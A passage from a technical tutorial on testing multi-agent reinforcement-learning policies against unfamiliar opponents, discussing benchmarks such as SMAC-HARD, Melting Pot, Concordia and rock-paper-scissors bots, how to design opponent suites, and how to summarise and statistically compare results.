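| Marines, marauders and medivacs (MMM) | 98 | 0 | 99 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 95 | 0 | 68 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 97 | 5 | 41 |
| 2 marines against 1 zealot | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 78 | 53 | 34 |

In the first battle, the new scripts are no harder to beat than the old enemy once QMIX has trained against them, so their difficulty explains none of the fall. In the third battle, the policy loses 92 points, but the reference reaches only 41%. By the same calculation as in the previous example, 56 of those points reflect the new scripts' greater difficulty and 36 reflect their novelty.

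The black-box result for the fourth battle is as bad as the first, but it isn't evidence of overfitting, because no algorithm in the study won that battle even after training on the new scripts. Deng and colleagues explain that the original zealot turns on whichever marine is attacking, so two marines can take turns attacking and keep it running back and forth. The new zealot sticks to one marine, which has to keep running without a mistake while the other shoots.

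In the last battle, the policy trained on the default enemy beats the reference by 19 points. The reference is evidently far from the best possible policy, and using it to estimate regret would give a negative number. Deng and colleagues suggest that this type of battle is an exception because it forces stalkers to learn kiting (alternately retreating and shooting). Kiting also works against the new scripts. They point out that black-box win rates were higher with four or five zealots than with three, where a cruder attack is enough to win in training. This holds for three of the four algorithms, but HAPPO's win rate fell from 37% with three zealots to 0% with four or five.

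Every row has the same weakness, because SMAC-HARD changed more than the enemy's behaviour. It also switched the maps to a two-player mode, rewrote part of the interface and made both sides' actions execute in parallel. When a policy's win rate falls from 98% to zero, those changes may partly explain the fall. Running the old attack order in the new interface would show how much they contribute.

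### Five seen and five unseen opponents

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by testing everything in one fixed simulator. Its policies are readable Python programs of 500 to 1,700 lines that play capture the flag at sea, with three agents on each side. A large language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. The study compares three systems for organising this search: ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and the team's own FAMOU. FAMOU adds its best programs to the pool of opponents during the search, gives more weight to the opponent the current champion handles worst, and retests promising programs over more games.

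Each system ran three times with each of two language models, for 400 rounds of rewriting per run. The final programs played 20 games against each of ten opponents, five seen and five unseen. The paper reports win rates overall and against unseen opponents. Because the two groups are the same size, the win rates against seen opponents can be calculated from these figures.

| System | Language model | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
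|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.743 | 0.617 | 0.126 |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.776 | 0.530 | 0.246 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.780 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.523 | 0.335 | 0.188 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.688 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.452 | 0.262 | 0.190 |

ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek has the highest win rate in the table against opponents seen in training, but also the largest gap between its seen and unseen win rates. A developer who tested only against training opponents would have picked it over FAMOU with DeepSeek, which wins nearly twice as often against unseen opponents. Ranking by gap alone would also be a mistake. OpenEvolve with Gemini has a smaller gap than FAMOU with Gemini, but only because it is weak against both seen and unseen opponents.

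The paper lists approximate strengths of 85% to 100% for the four handwritten opponents in the seen group and 0.53 to 0.96 for the five in the unseen group. If both sets of numbers are win rates against the platform's standard bot, the unseen opponents are weaker on average, so stronger opponents don't explain the gaps. But the paper explicitly defines the numbers this way only for the seen group. Comparisons between systems are safer because the systems in all six rows faced the same ten opponents.

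With three runs per method, a difference should be roughly three standard errors (the error to expect from variation between runs) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With DeepSeek, FAMOU's lead over ShinkaEvolve on unseen opponents is 0.275, about five standard errors, so it is convincing, as is its lead over OpenEvolve. With Gemini, FAMOU leads ShinkaEvolve by 0.195, which is less than two standard errors and may be due to chance. The data give no reliable order between ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve with either language model. FAMOU's own gap of 0.126 is also uncertain, since its win rate against seen opponents varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.141.

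Playing more games would not fix this, because the main uncertainty is what another run of the search would produce. But playing too few games can also make scores unreliable. In the team's preliminary experiments, scores from 3 games per opponent had almost no correlation with scores from 20 to 40 games.

FAMOU's lead may also come from extra computing, since it used more than the other two systems over the same number of rounds. The result therefore shows that FAMOU as a whole generalised better, but not that training against its own champions was the reason. A version without those champions scored lower, but the team ran it only once.

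A second cross-play table covers 1,800 games among the six configurations. FAMOU with DeepSeek again came first, with an average win rate of 0.698. But OpenEvolve with DeepSeek beat ShinkaEvolve in their direct matches, although it had ranked below ShinkaEvolve against the ten fixed opponents.

### What a fair test holds fixed

A test against a new opponent should change only the opponent. The policy and the opponents must be frozen, meaning that their parameters stay the same throughout the test. If the policy keeps learning, the last opponent faces a different policy from the first. The policy may adapt within a match if it would also do so when deployed, but its memory should then start in the same state for each opponent.

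SMAC-HARD shows that, besides the rules, the environment includes less obvious details such as the order in which the simulator executes actions, the format of the observations, and the time limit. A developer who has to change any of these can first run the old opponent in the new environment. The resulting score is the right baseline for the new opponent.

Every opponent should face the policy on the same list of starting positions and random seeds, with the policy playing the same side each time or each side equally often. Otherwise a run of easy starts can make an opponent look weaker than it is. Matching the seeds also makes small differences visible. The *SMAClite* check showed that the difficulty setting had no effect, and it could do so only because its runs were otherwise identical.

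The easiest condition to overlook is what the policy knows about its opponent. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a ship must get past a pirate by going left or right, and neither can see the other. If the ship always takes the same route, a pirate waiting there catches it. A ship that knows where this particular pirate waits takes the other route. Two test reports could therefore give very different scores for the same ship and pirate, depending on whether the ship had been told where the pirate was waiting.

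The reference policy can introduce the same difference. Training a reference against a single opponent in effect gives it that opponent's identity in advance, so part of its lead over the tested policy comes from that information. The comparison is fairer if the reference is trained against all the test opponents and has to infer from play which one it is facing.

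## Designing a suite of test opponents

Holding everything else fixed makes a comparison between opponents fair, but a developer still has to choose the opponents. A suite of nearly identical opponents can make almost any policy look robust, as the single scripted enemy in StarCraft did.

### Where opponents come from

The easiest opponent to build is a script, a set of hand-written rules. It behaves the same way in every test, and when a policy loses to it, the developer can read the rules to see why. Scripts are also the easiest way to produce behaviour that no successful learner would settle on, such as prey that never moves. However, they include only the behaviour their writers thought of.

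Checkpoints, the copies of a policy saved earlier in its training, take no extra work to produce and cover a range of skill from random play upwards. They can show whether a policy has forgotten how to beat an opponent it once beat. But since they all come from one learner, they are a poor test of how the policy handles unfamiliar styles, and if the policy trained against its own past copies, they are not held-out opponents. Checkpoints from another team's training run avoid both problems.

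An independently trained agent is new to the policy even if only the random seed differs, as the laser-tag results showed. But agents trained with the same algorithm and reward may still play in similar ways. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, got more variety by changing what each opponent was rewarded for. They trained a specialist in each item for a game where players collect rock, paper or scissors items before challenging each other. They also used short programs to chain learned behaviours together. For example, in a game about keeping a shared river clean, one opponent cleans only while others are cleaning. Before using an opponent, the team watched it for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected it if it didn't behave as intended.

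A developer can also reward opponents directly for being different. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained opponents one after another and gave each a bonus for choosing actions differently from the average of its predecessors. They made one set without the bonus, one with a small bonus and one with twice that bonus, both for a food-gathering game and for a version of the chase in which the tested agent is the prey. The scores of the learning methods they compared generally differed more when the opponents were more diverse, so a uniform suite would have hidden some of the differences. But they raised diversity in the training and test sets together, so the results don't show which mattered.

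A bonus for differing from the average of the existing opponents can reward a copy and overlook a new behavior. Suppose the first opponent always turns left and the second always turns right, so their average turns each way half the time. A third opponent that always turns left gets a large bonus because it is far from that average, even though it duplicates the first. An opponent that picks left or right at random with equal probability matches the average and gets no bonus, though neither existing opponent behaves that way.

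If a policy will interact with people, the developer can record people playing and train a network to predict their next action (behaviour cloning). Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, did this for the two-player cooking game Overcooked, with about 30 recorded games for each of four kitchens. A clone behaves plausibly only in situations that resemble the recordings. After one unusual move it may reach a situation it has no data for, make another mistake and drift further from the recorded play. The team also couldn't collect enough games from each person to clone individuals, so their clones differed only in the random seed and varied little.

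People are the most realistic opponents, provided they resemble the people the policy will meet in use, but they are slow and variable. In preliminary trials, Knott and colleagues found that differences between players made the results very hard to interpret without huge samples. Small trials also miss rare behaviour. If a situation comes up in one match in 1,000, a trial of 50 matches has a 95% chance of missing it, while a product that plays 100,000 matches will encounter it about 100 times. People may also change how they play once they get used to the policy, which no trial before release can capture.

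### Forty-three bots for rock-paper-scissors

The 43 programs, or bots, that Lanctot and colleagues collected for repeated rock-paper-scissors are a ready-made suite of scripts by many different programmers. Contestants in two tournaments in the early 2000s entered 25 of them, and the other 18 are "seed" bots, many of them deliberately weak. With 1,000 throws to a match, scores run from −1,000 to 1,000. Each bot can use the full history of the match but doesn't know which bot it is facing. Most of them fit into a few families:

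| How the bot chooses its throw | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed sequence or fixed odds | RockBot always plays rock, PiBot follows the digits of pi |
| Reaction to the last throw | CopyBot plays what beats the opponent's last throw, SwitchBot never repeats its own |
| Counts of past throws | FreqBot2, PredBot, Piedra, SweetRock |
| Markov chains (which throw tends to follow which) | Markov5, MarkovBails, RussRocker4, HalBot |
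| Switching to whichever of several strategies is winning | PhasenBott, PeterBot, MultiBot |
| Many predictors, plus guesses about the opponent's own predictions | IocaineBot, Greenberg |

IocaineBot won the first tournament. For each prediction of the opponent's next throw, it keeps a score for playing the counter, playing the counter to the opponent's counter, and so on, and uses the strategy with the best score so far. Greenberg won the second tournament by adding more predictors to the same design.

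The benchmark uses two main metrics. Population return is the player's average score per match across the suite of 43 bots. Within-population exploitability is the most that any of these bots wins from the player, which is the suite worst case with its sign reversed. The aggregate score is population return minus within-population exploitability.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
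|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| IocaineBot | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL (trained network) | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Biopic | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Best regret-minimising learner | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| RandBot (plays at random) | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 | −357.4 |

RussRocker4 ranks eighth of the 43 bots by population return but 29th by aggregate score, because it loses 530 points a match to one bot. PopRL trained against all 43 bots and another learning copy of itself, so its score is not a held-out result. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, was not trained on the game. It predicted the opponent's next throw from earlier throws, and a program played the throw that would beat it. The regret-minimising learner adjusts its choices during the match according to which ones would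 have scored best so far.

The strongest bot against a player can substitute for an exploiter trained against that player, and finding it takes less compute. Lanctot and colleagues tested this substitute by training two learning algorithms, each with four lengths of memory, against every bot separately and keeping the best of the eight results for each bot. These exploiters won 420.3 points a match on average. The suite's most damaging bot against each target won an average of 316.1, or 75.2% as much, and for most targets the share was between 50% and 100%. The suite, though varied, therefore missed about a quarter of the weakness that the exploiters found, and the exploiters may have missed some too.

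### Covering skill and style

A test suite needs weak opponents as well as strong ones, to show whether a policy wins the points available against them. Chinchilla loses 39.8 points a match to Greenberg, whereas random play breaks even against any opponent. A suite containing only Greenberg would therefore rank random play above Chinchilla, even though Chinchilla averages 201 points over the full suite.

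Points won against weak opponents can dominate an average score. Chinchilla earns about two thirds of its total over the 43 matches against the six bots with the lowest aggregate scores, and it loses to 15 of the others. Developers can guard against this by grouping opponents by skill and reporting results for each group separately.

Style is harder to measure. One approach is to give two opponents the same recorded situations and calculate how much their action probabilities differ.

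d_behaviour(σ, σ′) = average over situations s of ½ Σ_b |σ(b | s) − σ′(b | s)|

The result is 0 if the two always use the same probabilities and 1 if they never share an action. The other approach compares their effect on scores, using two columns of a cross-play table:

d_score(σ, σ′) = average over policies π of |U(π, σ) − U(π, σ′)|

The two measures can disagree. A prey that always flees upwards never makes the same move as one that always flees downwards, but a predator may catch both equally often. Opponents with similar designs can also have different effects. PeterBot and PhasenBott both switch to whichever of their strategies is winning, yet Chinchilla won 846 points a match from PeterBot and lost 46 to PhasenBott.

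For a test suite, an opponent's effect on scores matters more than its behaviour, since the purpose is to find opponents against which scores change. But comparisons based on scores depend on which policies are in the table. Policies from one training recipe may each score the same against two opponents, even though a policy trained differently would score much higher against one than the other. Behaviour is therefore a useful second check, especially early on, when the table has few policies.

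With either distance, a simple way to choose a suite is to start with one opponent and keep adding the candidate that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the suite. This leaves near-copies until last. (Duplicated opponents also distort the suite average.)

### Holding out whole families

The rock-paper-scissors bots can also be used to test how well learners cope with opponents they have never met. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network with memory to predict the throws of 30 randomly chosen bots, held out 13 others, and repeated this with ten different splits. The network was not given the bots' identities. It predicted 69.1% of throws correctly in games among the training bots and 55.7% in games among the held-out bots, still far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 57.8% when only the predicted bot was new and 67.4% when only its opponent was new, so most of the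 drop came from the predicted bot being unfamiliar.

Predicting a bot is easier than beating it, because many bots change their play once an opponent starts to exploit them. The network's 55.7% accuracy was measured on games between bots. If it kept that accuracy while playing, and its wrong guesses split evenly between the other two moves, countering every prediction would win it about 335 points a match, more than Greenberg averages.

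A second experiment measured scores directly. The reinforcement-learning algorithm IMPALA scored about 220 points a match when it trained and played against all 43 bots. When it trained against 33 and played the remaining ten, it averaged 120 to 130. The experiment used 50 random choices of the ten, so each bot was held out about a dozen times, and an unlucky draw of strong test bots is unlikely to explain the drop. Training IMPALA to also identify which training bot it was facing raised its score against held-out bots by 11 to 16 points.

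Both experiments held out bots at random, which makes the tests easier than meeting a new kind of opponent, because a held-out bot can have a close relative in the training set. For example, Greenberg extends IocaineBot, and when one of them is among IMPALA's ten held-out bots, the other has a 79% chance of being in the training set. To test against a new kind of opponent, a developer would hold out a whole row of the table of families, such as all the Markov-chain bots, and repeat the experiment for each row.

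Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues encountered the same problem in Kuhn poker, where it can be stated exactly. Two probabilities define the second player's sensible strategies, namely how often to bluff with a jack, the lowest of the three cards, and how often to call a bet with a queen. The optimal value of both is one third. The other strategies fall into six regions, each with its own winning counter-strategy. For instance, a first player who holds the queen and faces a bet should call if the opponent bluffs more than a third of the time and fold if it bluffs less. The first player should therefore fold in that position against an opponent that bluffs 5% of the time and also against one that bluffs 30% of the time, even though the two look quite different.

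The team trained against six opponents and tested against six new ones, one drawn at random from each region. The test opponents had new parameter values, but a policy that had learned a counter-strategy for each region could already beat all of them. Training on opponents from four regions and testing on opponents from the other two would be a stricter test.

### Melting Pot

Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot to make held-out opponents the standard test in multi-agent learning. It began with 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 test scenarios. Each scenario combines a substrate, which is the fixed part of a game, including its map, objects and rules, with a background population of ready-made bots. These bots play alongside the focal agents, which are the agents under test. Developers may train in the substrate for as long as they like, but never against the background population.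 The score is the focal agents' average return.

Each scenario also fixes the proportions of the two groups. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their way of playing still works when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the bots' conventions. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a company that makes self-driving cars, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare on the road or the majority. A third mode, universalisation, fills every place with copies of one focal policy. In a chemistry game, agents trained with one algorithm did well with their training partners and with the bots but poorly with copies of themselves. Some of them had specialised in one part of the job and relied on others to do the rest.

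The team tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards among all players during training. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two algorithms scored about as well as the selfish ones in training, but much closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, and uncooperative bots exploited them. Their training scores didn't show this weakness. In the river-cleaning game, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play, so neither version was the safer choice overall. The follow-up, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), typically mixes unfamiliar agents with agents from the tested population.

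Melting Pot scores are relative, so a score of 1 does not prove that an agent has played a scenario as well as possible. In the original study, 0 stands for the worst agent tested on a scenario and 1 for the best. The best was often an exploiter trained directly on that scenario, but sometimes the exploiter did worse than agents that had never seen the scenario. When the bots were strong, the exploiter had to learn against them from the start, whereas self-play opponents improve gradually. A later contest used a fixed range of baseline scores, and *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that an entry could score above 1 by beating the best baseline.

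A paper can also use Melting Pot without testing agents with unfamiliar co-players. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies communication between agents, trains and evaluates them in four of the games but omits the test scenarios because its subject is cooperation. Its results therefore don't show how well the agents would perform with co-players they hadn't trained with.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to agents that play in ordinary language. It analyses a contest held in late 2024. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a language model acts as game master and decides what happens after each action. The contest's five games include haggling over prices, deciding whether to join a strike, and negotiating an alliance between two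 villages. Teams submitted only the program around the language model, such as its memory and prompts, and every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

In resident scenarios, most players followed the submitted strategy and a few followed a background strategy. If the background players don't cooperate, such a scenario tests whether the majority keeps cooperating. In visitor scenarios, a single submitted agent joined a majority of background players. If those players cooperate, the scenario tests whether the agent can recognise and follow their customs. Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months, but the organisers ranked the 25 final entries on 14 held-out ones.

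The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. An average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

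Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, and Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting. But the held-out scenarios also changed the time, the place and the number of players, so unfamiliar co-players may explain only part of the drop. The model sometimes produced output unrelated to the game, and today's models are far stronger, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. The contest's design is more useful. In the final, the leading entries played each other, and the winner had ranked fourth in the first stage.

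### Hand-written tests

The average score across a suite can hide a failure that happens in only a few situations. To catch such failures, Knott and colleagues borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, which are small checks that a program gives the right output for a particular input. Their agents play Overcooked with teammates rather than opponents, but the method doesn't depend on that.

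Each test puts the agent in a situation where any sensible player would know what to do. In some tests, the right action depends only on the position. For example, if a finished soup is on the counter, the agent should deliver it whoever its partner is. In others, the right action depends on the partner. If the agent is blocking a partner who is carrying a soup, the agent should step aside. In the hardest tests, the agent also needs memory, for example to notice that its partner has stopped moving and take over its jobs. The first two groups correspond roughly to the two causes of failure against new opponents, unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar responses. The team varied the starting positions in each test because learned agents can react to irrelevant details. It also discarded situations with no clear right answer.

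They then compared several training methods on these tests and on average reward with 20 test partners. The two measures often disagreed:

- Starting training games from positions in recorded human games improved the test results in almost every category, but average reward stayed the same or fell.
- Training with a mixture of human clones and hand-written planners, instead of clones alone, raised average reward significantly but left the test results about the same.

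The second result probably reflects the test partners more than the agent. Ten of the 20 partners were clones and ten were planners, so the mixed training group contained the same two families as the test group.

No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-written planner passed 86% of the tests about positions, 95% of those about partners and 75% of those that require memory, so the tests are not unreasonably hard. However, because they are scripted, they cover only situations that someone thought of.

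Similar tests are easy to write for the chase game. For example, if a prey is standing still beside the predator, the predator should step onto it. In games where a player has to be unpredictable, no single action is right, so the test should check the result over many repetitions.

### A design procedure

For a predator policy in the chase game, a developer could put the suite together in seven steps.

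1. State which prey the policy will meet and how often. If nobody knows, as with the self-driving cars, write down several plausible mixtures and test them all. The statement should cover the other predator too, since the policy may have to hunt alongside a copy of itself or a stranger.

2. List families of behaviour. Prey might flee from the nearest predator, circle an obstacle, run along the edge of the field or lure the two predators apart. People who didn't build the policy should add to the list. Knott and colleagues found further cases by watching their agents play and by playing against them in deliberately unusual ways.

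3. Fill each family from more than one source and at more than one level of skill. The fleeing family could include a simple script, a half-trained agent and a fully trained one. Add weak and odd prey as well, including one that never moves, one that moves at random and one that runs straight at the predators.

4. Play a few different predators against every candidate, fill in the cross-play table, and remove prey that are close to another in both behaviour and effect on scores.

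5. Hold out whole families. With six families, the developer can train on five and test on the sixth, then rotate until each has been held out once. The six results show which kinds of novelty hurt most, which a single random split would average away.

6. Keep at least one further family secret from everyone who trains or tunes the policy. A developer who tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best held-out score has used those opponents for selection, so they no longer count as held out. The Concordia organisers limited this by giving feedback only on public scenarios during development. The Melting Pot scenarios and the 43 bots are public, so a good score on them is weaker evidence unless the developer can show that they played no part in the policy's design.

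7. Refresh the suite. When a prey turns up that beats the policy in use, add it and look for others of the same family. Opponents that have become familiar can move to the training set, with new secret ones to replace them. A fixed core should stay in place from one edition to the next, and the developer should rerun older policies on the new opponents, since otherwise a fall in scores could mean either a worse policy or a harder suite.

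## Summarising results across opponents

In the earlier example, policy X scored +8, +6 and −4 against opponents A, B and C, and policy Y scored +2, +2 and +1. X leads on average, by 3.33 to 1.67. Now suppose the designer adds four more opponents to the suite, and all four turn out to play exactly like C:

X: (8 + 6 − 5 × 4) / 7 = −0.86

Y: (2 + 2 + 5 × 1) / 7 = 1.29

Y now leads, although neither policy has changed and the suite contains no new behaviour. With two copies of C, X and Y tie at 1.5, and three copies are enough to put Y ahead.

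If five in seven of the opponents X meets in deployment play like C, −0.86 is the right forecast for it. But copies usually get into a suite because a script is easy to vary or because one training run yields dozens of checkpoints. Adding exact copies of an opponent can change the average, but not the worst case or the maximum regret, which each depend only on the most extreme opponent.

### Nash averaging

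*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to choose the weights so that adding copies doesn't change the results. For a table of policies against opponents, the method has four steps.

1. Put the scores on a common scale, if different columns use different units.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game between two imaginary players. One picks a policy, or a mixture of policies, to make the score high. The other picks an opponent, or a mixture, to make it low.
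3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Rate each policy by its average score against the equilibrium mixture of opponents.

For X, Y and Z, the equilibrium is Y against C, because no policy scores better than Y against C and Y scores no lower against any other opponent. All the weight on the opponents' side therefore goes to C, and the ratings are +1 for Y, 0 for Z and −4 for X. If there are five copies of C, they share that weight and the ratings don't change.

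Nash averaging also rates policies that play each other. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. They measure results in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 99% chance of winning counts as +4.6 and a 1% chance as −4.6. All three policies average zero. If a second copy of C joins, B's average rises to +1.15 because it beats both copies, and A's falls to −1.15. Nash averaging gives A and B a weight of one third each and the two copies of C one sixth each, which keeps every rating at zero.

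The first example shows the drawback. A and B get zero weight, so X's large wins against them have no effect and the Nash average measures only performance against C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the general criticism that Nash averaging may evaluate agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. It also points out that immunity to copies leaves no mechanism for giving important tasks more weight. For example, a developer who knows that A is the most common opponent can't increase A's weight by including it more often.

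Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes an adversarial view and takes control away from the user. They also show that its results can change abruptly. In one example, three policies start in a cycle and the first gradually gets stronger. All three ratings stay at zero until the first policy no longer loses to either of the others. The second policy's rating then drops straight to −1.5, which corresponds to winning 18% of its games against the first. Near such a point, a little noise in the scores can decide whether a policy ties for first or comes last.

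### Why one rating can mislead

The Elo system, familiar from chess, gives each player a single number r and predicts results from the difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

If A has a higher rating than B, and B a higher rating than C, the formula has to favour A over C, so it can't represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so the prediction for every pairing is 50%, even though one side always wins.

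*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found a cycle among trained policies for Pokémon battles. "Fictitious" learned by fictitious self-play. "Cloned" used the same method but started from a network that imitated human players. "Oracle" trained against an equilibrium mixture of its own past copies, as in PSRO. Each pair played 100 games with the same team of Pokémon.

| Winner | Loser | Games | Winner's Elo | Loser's Elo |
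|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Cloned | 83–17 | 1717 | 1768 |
| Cloned | Oracle | 83–17 | 1768 | 1573 |
| Oracle | Fictitious | 62–38 | 1573 | 1717 |

Any ranking of these three mispredicts at least one pairing, and the Elo ratings mispredict two. Cloned has the highest rating of all 11 players, but a developer who expects to meet Fictitious should not choose it. Results became less cyclic when the policies trained and played with more teams, so the size of the problem may depend on the version of the game.

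A cycle in the data can also arise by chance. If three policies are equally good and each pair plays an odd number of games, the results will form a cycle a quarter of the time. The closest result in the Pokémon cycle is 62–38, a margin that two equal players would reach or exceed about once in 50 such matches.

As with the average, a player's Elo rating can rise when more copies of an opponent it beats are added to the pool. Elo has another weakness. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo, can fail to give first place to a competitor that beats every other one head to head.

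Recent rating methods deal with cycles in two ways. Some keep a single number but make it equal for policies that only beat each other in a circle. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, extending Nash averaging to games with many players and partly shared interests, such as the chase. The method assumes a mediator who draws a combination of policies, one for each player, from a known distribution. A policy's rating is the average gain to a player who ignores the mediator and always uses that policy instead. The method picks the distribution that makes the largest such gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the policies that reach this limit, and repeats this for the rest. In a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, a plain average ranked rock first, but ranked scissors first once the population contained many near-copies of paper. The deviation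 ratings of rock, paper and scissors were equal in both cases.

Khalaf and colleagues study the sudden jumps in maximal lotteries, which are equilibrium mixtures much like those in Nash averaging but use win margins instead of log-odds. To address the jumps, they choose the mixture with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible data sets. When they split votes on language models by the language of the prompt, the ordinary lottery put all its weight on one model, while the robust version spread it over four. A test of game policies could split the results by map or starting position instead.

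Other methods add information to the single number. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) combines an Elo rating for each player with a small learned table of which categories of player counter which. An earlier method by Balduzzi and colleagues adds two numbers per player to the Elo rating. For three Go programs that formed a cycle, it picked the right favourite in all three pairings, while plain Elo got two wrong. Methods like these are most useful when there are too many pairings to play or to print. For a suite of ten opponents, the full row of scores is short enough to show.

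Voting rules treat each opponent as a voter that ranks the policies by their scores against it, then combine the rankings without using ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that one of these rules, Ranked Pairs, keeps the same winner when copies of a policy are added. Copies of an opponent can still change the winner, because they act as extra voters. A and B would both vote for X over Y, but five copies of C would outvote them.

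### Few games and few opponents

A suite average is uncertain for two reasons. Luck affects the games against each opponent, and a different set of opponents would have given a different average. Suppose a developer draws m opponents at random from some large population and plays n games against each. If the policy's true scores against different opponents have variance σ²_opp, and single games against one opponent have variance σ²_game, then

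Var(suite average) = σ²_opp / m + σ²_game / (mn)

The first term doesn't contain n because each opponent contributes one draw from the population, however many games the policy plays against it. Playing more games only makes the estimate of that draw more precise. The table shows the effect when the standard deviation is 20 points between opponents and 50 points between games.

| Opponents (m) | Games each (n) | Total games | Variance from opponents | Variance from games | Standard error |
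|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 80 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 80 | 0.05 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 8 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.4 |

A hundred times as many games against the same five opponents barely helps. Spreading the original 500 games over 50 opponents cuts the error by more than half. (The developer still needs enough games per opponent to read the individual scores, so one game each is rarely a good plan.)

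Published intervals often cover only the second term. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played 900,000 hands of two-player poker, 20,000 for each pair. The leader, GPT-5.2, won 47 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a 95% interval from 40 to 54. The team calculated the interval by resampling blocks of 100 hands, because the models remember earlier hands within a block. This accounts properly for luck in the play, but GPT-5.2 played all 180,000 of its hands against the same nine rivals, so the interval doesn't show how much it would win against a new opponent.

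### What a clean record proves

A developer may report that no opponent in the suite beat the policy. Suppose a share q of all opponents in the population would beat it. The chance that none of m randomly drawn opponents belongs to that share is (1 − q)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

The limit is 45% for 5 opponents and 6.7% for 43, the size of the rock-paper-scissors suite. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 opponents and no defeats. For large suites of m opponents, the limit is approximately 3/m. The calculation also assumes enough games against each opponent to be sure who beat whom.

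Both this limit and the variance formula require a random sample, but suites are seldom random because designers pick opponents that are available, easy to write or interesting. Testing against fifty scripted prey from five families shows little more about a sixth family than testing against five prey would, so m is closer to 5 than to 50 when estimating performance against a new family. The opponents a policy meets in use may not be a random sample either, since those that discover how to beat it have the most reason to come back. With a hand-picked suite, the formulas are best treated as giving a lower bound on the uncertainty.

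### Comparing two policies on the same opponents

Developers need to compare two policies more often than they need to know how good either one is. If both policies face the same opponents, the natural method is to subtract one policy's score from the other's for each opponent and analyse the differences. This removes the effect of opponents that are hard for both policies. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √m, where m is the number of opponents.

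The win counts that Angliss and colleagues published allow such a comparison between Cloned and Fictitious. Each cell gives wins in 100 games.

| Opponent | Cloned | Fictitious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 99 | 98 | +1 |
| Always the most powerful move | 94 | 52 | +42 |
| Hand-written heuristics | 78 | 60 | +18 |
| Language model | 100 | 98 | +2 |
| Self-play | 39 | 70 | −31 |
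| Oracle | 83 | 38 | +45 |
| Imitation of humans | 96 | 88 | +8 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 62 | 63 | −1 |
| Imitation, then oracle | 89 | 78 | +11 |
| **Average** | **82.2** | **71.7** | **+10.6** |

For these nine opponents, the only error comes from luck in the games and is about 1.7 points, so Cloned's lead is secure. For new opponents of a similar kind, the standard error is 7.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +28, so Fictitious might well be the better choice. Pairing reduced the standard error only modestly, from 9.6 to 7.7 points, because the two policies mostly have trouble with different opponents.

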